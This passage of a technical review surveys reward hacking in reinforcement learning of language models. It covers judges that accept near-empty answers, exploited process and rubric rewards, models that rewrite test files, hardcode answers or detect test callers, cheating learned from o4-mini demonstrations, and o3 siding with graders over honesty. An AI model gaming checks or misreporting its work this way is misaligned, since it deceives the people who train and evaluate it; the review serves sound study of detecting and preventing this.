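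$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score, $x$ the problem and $\sigma$ the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the first response is the better one. Any feature that separates the two responses can lower this loss. If the preferred responses were usually longer, the grader may learn to reward length.

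A generative judge often needs no extra training. It is prompted to write yes or no to indicate whether the response matches the reference answer, sometimes after some reasoning. Pan and colleagues list two known biases: such judges favour text from their own model, and when they compare two responses, the order of the responses affects their judgment.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution given the steps before it. Depending on how its developers labelled the training data, the score estimates either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed from that point. Training code often combines the scores into one reward. For three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the last score is 0.9, the minimum is 0.4 and the product is 0.32. The weak middle step therefore doesn't lower the reward if the code uses the last score, but it cuts the reward by more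 than half if the code uses the minimum or the product.

Pan and colleagues also point out that a learned grader is trained on only a finite set of responses. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the grader has to score text that is less and less like its training data.

### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the final policy's outputs consisted of the same stock opening with no solution after it, and nearly all the others were similar openings. The judge had the reference answers but still rated about 90% of these outputs correct.

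Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses, each a blank, a punctuation mark or a stock opening, on questions from five benchmarks. They also measured how well the judges agreed with human graders on 500 ordinary responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
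| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained by Zhao's team | 0.1% | 0.90 |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen agreed with humans better than the 7-billion-parameter version, but accepted about five times as many empty responses. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave in training, where the policy may stop writing them.

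Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. In support of this, the large Qwen's acceptance rate on the MATH problems fell from 78.7% to 2.8% when the question was removed from the prompt. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs to see the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

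Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably lower its acceptance rate. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the large Qwen but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the small one.

The retrained judge in the table was trained on 160,000 graded responses plus 20,000 fragments labelled as wrong. Each fragment was the first sentence of a model-written solution, which usually states a method without applying it. None of the ten test responses was among the fragments, so the judge had generalised beyond them. However, Zhao's team tested it only on fixed responses, and training a policy against it might still expose other weaknesses.

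In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) used GRPO to train policies against a Qwen3-30B judge and against the same judge retrained on strings known to fool it, with ten random seeds per dataset. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH and 3 of 10 on GSM8K collapsed as false positives took over. With the retrained judge, none of the 20 runs collapsed, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Gupta and Joshi add that 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, and that retraining cut their average number from 655 to 42. However, a new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases.

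Five of the ten runs collapsed, so a single run can establish little. A group that had trained only once on MATH with the original judge would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Discriminative graders seem harder to fool with nonsense than generative ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, in experiments by Huang's group, simple patterns deceived generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers were robust to them. But discriminative graders can also reject many correct responses. One discriminative reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

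Subtler manipulation does work on them. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight discriminative reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one that exploits a likely weakness. Each model scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where chance is 50%. In the pairs that tested whether removing expressions of doubt could raise the score, one model preferred the good response only 21% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones. The two results are compatible if these graders detect empty responses easily but are less reliable on fluent responses that are slightly worse than they look.

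### Scores for reasoning steps

The main argument for process rewards is that they can help models learn from hard problems. With outcome rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and on 82.9% of a harder set. One pass of ordinary GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A process reward model could still identify the better failed rollouts and credit the sound steps within them.

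Later evidence on process rewards is less favourable than *DeepSeekMath*'s early results. Liu and colleagues conclude that process models are often better than outcome models at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Choosing among finished solutions is less likely to exploit the grader's errors, because the solutions do not change in response to its scores.

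In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With a process reward model from the Skywork family, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one problem in 30.

To find out what the policy had learned, they took its solutions to AIME 2025 problems and had them rephrased without changing the mathematics:

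| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training added 0.395 to the reward, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. In a separate test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered a larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the 43% probably reflects wording that the policy learned because the process model rewards it.

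Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% the content component because it survives rephrasing, but this does not show that reasoning improved. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, and a policy can earn reward with content that only looks like progress. Elaborate but mistaken derivations, for example, would also survive rephrasing.

A second process model, from the Qwen family, failed differently. It looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score. The policy soon produced only one sentence, which said that it would solve the problem. That sentence contains no mistake, so the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. This model had resisted a direct search for strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions better than the other process models had, so passing such a test evidently does not show that a grader is safe to train against.

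Agrawal's team compared several ways of using a process model. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model after training with a different reward:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer (ordinary GRPO) | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Correct answer, or product of step scores if every rollout fails | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
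| VeriGate's step rewards alone | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Correct answer, or VeriGate's step rewards if every rollout fails | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Replacing the answer check with the process model lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40 points, but the loss depended on the policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two rewards led to 92.3% and 92.0%.

The safer method, VeriGate (last row), uses the process model only when the answer check gives no signal. If a group has both correct and wrong rollouts, training is ordinary GRPO. If all rollouts fail, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, much as in *DeepSeekMath*. VeriGate then normalises these sums across the group to get the advantages.

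Most of the protection comes from restricting when the process model is used. With this restriction, even the crude product of step scores does little harm, while without it VeriGate's own step rewards do worse than ordinary GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum leaves the advantages unchanged, and they argue that this blocks a common form of reward hacking. But a stylistic habit that raises the score of every step raises the sums by different amounts. With four steps, an extra 0.1 per step adds 0.4 to the first sum and 0.1 to the last, so the proof does not cover this case.

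The paper reports average gains over ordinary GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative gains on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. The largest relative gain for the 7-billion-parameter model, 50% on AIME, corresponds to one more correct answer out of 30.

### Two faults in rubric rewards

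For open-ended tasks, a rubric divides quality into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

A rubric for a question about fever might give 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for describing when to see a doctor and 2 for mentioning fluids. A response that names the cause and mentions fluids but doesn't say when to see a doctor should earn 0.7. If the judge mistakenly decides that the response implied this advice, the judge gives it 1.0. A second response that meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous dose of medicine earns 1.0 even from a judge that makes no mistakes. This error comes from the rubric, which has no criterion for dosage.

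Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on 17% of verdicts in medicine and 24% in science, while the strong judge disagreed on 8% in both.

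Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the training judge had newly begun to give credit, and calculated what share of this credit all three panel members rejected:

| Domain and judge | Share of new credit rejected by the panel |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
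| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge could happen even if the policy did not cheat more over time, because mistaken credit makes up a larger share of new credit once genuine improvement slows. But scores on an outside benchmark, HealthBench, suggest real harm. The weak-judge policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy kept improving. Repeating the weak-judge experiment in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the same pattern.

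The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving credit when only part of a criterion was met, treating an implied point as stated, and accepting a response just because it was on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same.

A better judge does not correct flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud's team asked the three panel models to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the base model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

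The weighting of the rubrics may explain this result. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Responses also grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with a rebalanced rubric, so the link between the weighting and these changes is only a correlation, and they ran each configuration with only one seed. The judges that graded without the rubric were also language models, and their judgments may be biased by response length.

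Other studies confirm that how the rubric is written matters. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubric writers had them. Two recent methods try to limit the damage from flawed rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy cannot adapt to a fixed list, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. Leaving criteria out cannot supply a missing one, so only *RubricArmor* could have caught the dangerous dose.

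The time a policy takes to exploit a biased judge varies widely. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a rubric judge so that they could see exactly when the reward diverged from quality. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases at between 68 and 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A 100-step run could therefore end before the policy starts to exploit a bias, which would make a faulty judge look reliable.

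### When the training judge also measures the gain

A judge's errors distort results more when the same judge supplies the reward and scores the trained policy, because training then rewards the same wrong answers that the evaluation counts as correct. Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly both before and after training. The judge accepts all correct answers and, at first, 10% of the wrong ones, so the policy scores 46%. If training teaches the policy to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the score rises to 76%. The reported gain would be 30 points, even though the policy is correct no more often than before.

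Several of the experiments above would have looked like successes if the training judge had been the only measure. Zhao's collapsed policy would have appeared about 90% accurate. In Mahmoud's weak-judge runs, the training judge gave its highest scores at or near the last checkpoint, although the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

Agrawal and colleagues provide a direct comparison on hard problems. They scored two trained policies with the process model used in training, with a second process model and by the final answer:

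| Policy trained with | Training process model | Second process model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The two process models rank the policies in opposite orders, and the policies perform almost equally on the answer check. Agrawal's team takes the second model's scores as evidence that VeriGate improved the reasoning. Those scores show that the first policy's advantage was specific to the grader used in its training. They are weaker evidence that VeriGate's reasoning is sound, because both policies produced so few correct answers.

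Using a different judge for evaluation is thus a clear improvement, but it does not guarantee independence. *Rubric Dropout* grades each response twice every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger model from another family, and tracks how far the two diverge. This method catches only errors that the two judges do not share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they amounted to about two independent votes. They describe another study in which policies trained against judges that reason before their verdict learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger evaluation judge. One such policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

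A result can be circular when training and evaluation share a rubric, even if the judges differ. Mahmoud's three panel models had no part in the training, but they found a gain only when they graded with the rubric. HealthBench has a milder form of this problem. Physicians wrote its criteria independently of the training rubrics, but about 76% of the criteria's weight also rewards the presence of content, so a policy that has learned to include more will tend to score well.

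Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and calculated how much less likely the policy was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write as if the rubric were always in its prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so researchers could use it to decide when to stop training. They could not use it to detect a bad rubric, because the gap would also be small for a policy that had fully learned one.

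## Unit tests as rewards for writing code

A verifier for code can run the policy's program against unit tests that come with the programming problem. These short checks call a function with a chosen input and compare its output with the expected one. The training software extracts the program from each rollout and usually gives a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

Unit tests are leaky when they check too little and so accept wrong programs. For example, if a problem asks for the largest number in a list and the tests use only positive numbers, a program that starts its search from 0 passes every test, but it returns 0 instead of −2 for the list [−5, −2]. Tests also fail as a reward when the policy can get around them. It may write a program that returns stored answers for the test inputs, or it may rewrite the test file so that every check passes. Rewriting the file works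 on any problem, so training can reinforce it across problems, whereas exploiting a gap in one problem's tests rarely helps with the next.

### Leaky tests and the training curve

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of leaky tests by training the same model with two test suites. The exercises came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+ extends this set with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises in ten runs of 400 GRPO steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used only the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the method and criteria for the main comparison.

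The runs with the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward. Zhang scored both groups with the extra tests on 292 other exercises, and the runs with the original tests were only 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The training rollouts explain the difference between the two numbers. With the original tests as the reward, 50.0% of rollouts passed both suites and another 8.8% passed only the original tests. With the extra tests as the reward, 50.4% passed them. Good programs were therefore about equally common in both groups, but the original tests also rewarded some programs that the extra tests rejected. These false rewards raise the training curve, which is based on the original tests, but not the final score, which is based on a different suite.

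Zhang's results also suggest why the false rewards did so little harm. GRPO does not favour wrong programs over right ones when both pass in the same group. In about 12% of the groups with any reward, every rewarded program was a false positive, which could have taught the policy to make more such mistakes. But the false positives' share of all rewards rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected existing errors and did not teach the policy to exploit the tests.

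Only about 48% of the false positives contained real bugs. The rest had other causes, such as an extra test that rejected correct code. Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results, and false rewards did not grow over runs of 800 steps. These are all small models on short exercises, so larger models might still learn to exploit tests that miss bugs.

A check that took little compute predicted before training which exercises would produce false rewards. For each exercise, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. The false rewards were also concentrated, with 18 exercises accounting for about half of them.

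An unchanged score does not always mean unchanged programs. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on programming-contest problems, where tests with large inputs are meant to catch slow programs. They varied how many of these tests counted towards the reward:

$$R_k(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test with input length below } 10^k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

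A small $k$ lets slow programs earn the reward. On hard problems, policies trained with a small $k$ ran out of time or memory more often, while those trained with stricter tests gave more wrong answers or crashed more often. Both solved nearly the same share of problems, so the solve rate alone does not show that the looser reward produced slower programs.

### Wrong patches in real projects

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. For each task, a model writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code), which is graded by running the project's tests. Each task also has a gold patch, the change the project's developers made.

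Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a language model attack 49 of these tasks by writing patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. The first version of the audit reported success on 14 tasks (28.6%), and Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5%. Rajan later ran the patches alongside the gold patches and found that three of the 14 tasks had passed only with the correct fix. The corrected figure is 11 of 49, or 22.4%.

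This rate depends on the attacker and on what counts as wrong:

| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the gold patch | Tasks where it differs on a case the report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

In the first two rows, the attacker saw the beginning of the gold patch, which a policy in training would not see. The middle column may also include valid alternative solutions, so the last column is the safer measure of wrong patches. Some patches were clearly cheating, including one that checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside the two tests. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten.

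An attack shows what the tests would accept, but not how often a model submits such a patch without being asked to cheat. To estimate this, Rajan examined 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the task described. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and the range was 6.4% to 10.5% when a second reviewer's verdicts were included. Similar audits of two other training sets found 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these verdicts.

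Project tests also reject correct patches, often because they require a detail that the task never mentions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of the same kind. Two families of models wrote alternative patches that followed the task description. The auditors ran the tests on these patches and concluded that the tests for 1,091 tasks (48%) reject correct work. Both model families confirmed this for 963 of those tasks.

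Adding tests to catch wrong patches can make this problem worse. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 61.9% of those that ran properly failed on the gold patch. A lower score on a benchmark with added tests may therefore mean that the new tests catch more wrong patches or that they reject more correct ones.

### Cheating inherited from examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that a policy can either solve or cheat on. The policy must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target, such as 2 × 3 × 4 for a target of 24. It receives a test file and a solution file that also contains the numbers and the target, and it can edit both. The reward depends on the edited files, but the researchers also check the expression against the original puzzle. They count a response as cheating if it passes the edited tests without solving that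 puzzle.

When Khalifa's group trained eight models with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle.

Developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions before they start reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these (some 190) passed because o4-mini had cheated without being told to. The researchers then trained the six models that had not previously cheated to imitate these solutions. The models still rarely cheated at first, but reinforcement learning made some of them cheat much more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in more than 96% of responses. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

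A model with a low rate could still learn to cheat more. In another experiment, Khalifa's group used only 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with each mixture. The 5% mixture contained only 100 cheating examples, fewer than the original data contained, so their share seems to matter more than their number.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the test file accept everything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not imitated any examples, changed the target to match an expression it could compute.

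Some of this behaviour carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. A judge model checked for programs that just stored the answers to visible tests. Among the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct programs that passed those tests, the judge flagged 3% before this training and 38% after.

The most effective remedy was to remove the cheating examples before imitation. Cheating then stayed near zero during reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. Finding the cheating examples requires a check independent of the tests, because o4-mini's cheating solutions had passed them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with 10% cheating examples, and ordinary training again led Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to edit the test file. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations, most of which were honest, largely prevented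 these edits.

### Cheating that stops and returns

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that a policy can stop cheating early in training and start again later. They trained two small models on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the function that runs the tests, without suggesting that they do so.

In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the tests with new ones, but the policy's own programs failed these too. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly tried to solve the problems. It then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds. If training had ended at step 20, the policy would have appeared to have stopped cheating.

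Wu and Tang compared these policies with others trained without access to the tests. They measured cheating with access to the tests and accuracy without it:

| Model | Access to tests in training | Cheating rate | LeetCode pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The return to cheating seems to depend on how often honest solutions earn a reward. When Wu and Tang used easy and medium problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. Limiting how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update made both models return to cheating sooner.

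GRPO's normalisation strengthens this effect. If one rollout in 16 cheats successfully and the other 15 fail, the cheating rollout has an advantage of +3.87. If eight others earn the same reward without cheating, all nine have an advantage of only +0.88. *Kevin* (2025), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, gives the same explanation for cheating by a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, which could solve more of the tasks. But the larger model also took shortcuts, rewriting only the simple operations and not the ones worth speeding up.

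### Models that aim to please the grader

Even a model that leaves the tests alone may do so only because it expects to be caught if it tampers with them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. Reward hacking does not require this reasoning. A reward-seeking model may behave as intended as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

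Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believe about their graders. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the effect of the grader is

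$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users do not})-R(\text{users prefer } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with users.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing its task. This time the documents set the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

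| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before training on any documents. Its dishonesty therefore did not come from documents about a grader that rewards task completion, though documents about a grader that rewards honesty almost eliminated it. In another experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the grader's average effect from 33 to 86 percentage points.

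The o3 result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not contradict the o3 result.

The variety of the training tasks may be one reason for such differences. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a simple mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can raise scores on many kinds of task, unlike a trick that works on only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, provides a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help explain why reward-seeking grows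 in some runs and not in others.

### Counting detected cheating as failure

Cheating also affects the benchmark scores of released models. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

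An evaluator can correct a score by counting invalid passes as failures. If a model passes a share $s$ of tasks and a share $f$ of those passes is invalid, the corrected score is $s(1-f)$. The difficulty is estimating $f$. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches by leading models on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, looking for wrong solutions whether or not the model had cheated. The result depended on how strict the rule was:

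| Rule for rejecting a pass | Patches rejected | Share | A score of 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% | 35.8% |
| Two model reviewers also call it wrong | 47 | 3.5% | 57.9% |
| A stricter model review confirms it | 12 | 0.9% | 59.5% |

Rajan also cites TestJack, an audit that writes new tests for each passing attempt and rejected 43.5% of the attempts it examined on DeepSWE. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but the table shows that the choice of rule alone can produce a difference this large. Corrected scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same rule.

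The correction also assumes that the detector works equally well for both models. If one model rewrites test files openly and another hides its cheating, only the first loses points. Comparing a model before and after training has the same problem, since training can change how it cheats.

Counting a cheated task as a failure also assumes that the model would not have solved it honestly. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its raw score is 70%, and its corrected score is 50%. Leaving out the cheated tasks gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, but this assumes they were no harder than the others. Wu and Tang's results suggest that models cheat more when they cannot solve the problems, in which case 62.5% would be too high.

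A more direct method is to remove the opportunity to cheat and repeat the evaluation, as Wu and Tang did. This requires no estimate of $f$, but it works only for loopholes the evaluator knows about. It also measures what the model can do after training, which may be less than it could have learned. Without access to the tests, the Phi-4-mini policy that had learned to cheat solved 1.2% of the problems, while the policy trained without access solved 15.2%.

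## Comparing update rules: PPO, GRPO and their variants

Even when every reward is correct, the update rule can push the policy in an unintended direction. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that both divisions bias what the policy learns. Several variants of GRPO change these divisions, but their developers tested them on different models and data, so it is hard to tell which rule is best.

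### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages the token scores within each rollout first, so each token of a rollout with $|o_i|$ tokens has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$ in the objective. Suppose again that two of eight rollouts are correct, so that each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Each token then has a weight of −0.00058 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.00014, a quarter as much, in one of 4,000 tokens. Among correct answers, the same division gives more weight to each token of the short ones. Training therefore tends to make wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter.

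R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training, and researchers often read such growth as a sign that a policy is learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the growth comes from GRPO's division by response length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response's length and does not divide by the standard deviation. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter, which saved tokens, but left accuracy about the same. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the difference cannot be attributed to the division by length alone.

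*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reports an apparently opposite effect, in which GRPO produced shorter answers, some with no reasoning at all, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Both effects fit the formula, which favours short answers when they earn a reward and long ones when they don't. A rise or fall in average length under GRPO is therefore poor evidence about reasoning.

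PPO has the same problem in practice. Liu, Chen and colleagues give a PPO formula that sums over tokens without dividing, but all five open-source PPO programs they examined divide by response length. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba study of common training techniques, includes the division in PPO's formula. Two papers that both name PPO may therefore have used different objectives.

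### Dividing by the standard deviation

When one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. When four are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.0. Without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5. The division therefore gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

The extra weight does not make these questions dominate. The absolute values of the eight advantages sum to 5.3 for the question with one success and 8.0 for the question with four, compared with 1.75 and 4.0 without the division. The harder question's total therefore rises from 44% to 66% of the other question's.

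For large groups, one can state exactly what the division changes. If $p$ is the policy's chance of solving a question, the undivided rule raises the average of $p$ over all questions, which is also what pass@1 measures. The divided rule raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, because

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

and the right-hand side is the reciprocal of the standard deviation. The division thus sets a different goal, which values a rise from 1% to 2% more than a rise from 50% to 51%. Learning from rare successes may even pay off later in training, so whether the division does harm is a question for experiments.

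*Tricks or Traps?* found that dividing advantages by the standard deviation of rewards across the whole batch can destabilize training on easy problems. Nearly all rollouts soon succeeded, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it produced oversized updates. Removing the division stabilized training on easy problems but made little difference on hard ones.

### Is the group's mean biased?

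Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, find a problem with the mean reward that GRPO subtracts. Groups with identical rewards teach the policy nothing, so Yang's team considers only the mixed ones. If $\hat p$ is the share of correct rollouts in a group of $G$, its average over mixed groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^{G}}{1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}}$$

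When the policy solves a question 10% of the time and each group has eight rollouts, the group mean reward averages 0.176 instead of 0.10, because the 43% of groups without a correct rollout are excluded. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, a wrong answer has an average advantage of −0.17 instead of its true value of −0.10, and a correct answer has 0.79 instead of 0.90. On easy questions, the errors have the opposite sign.

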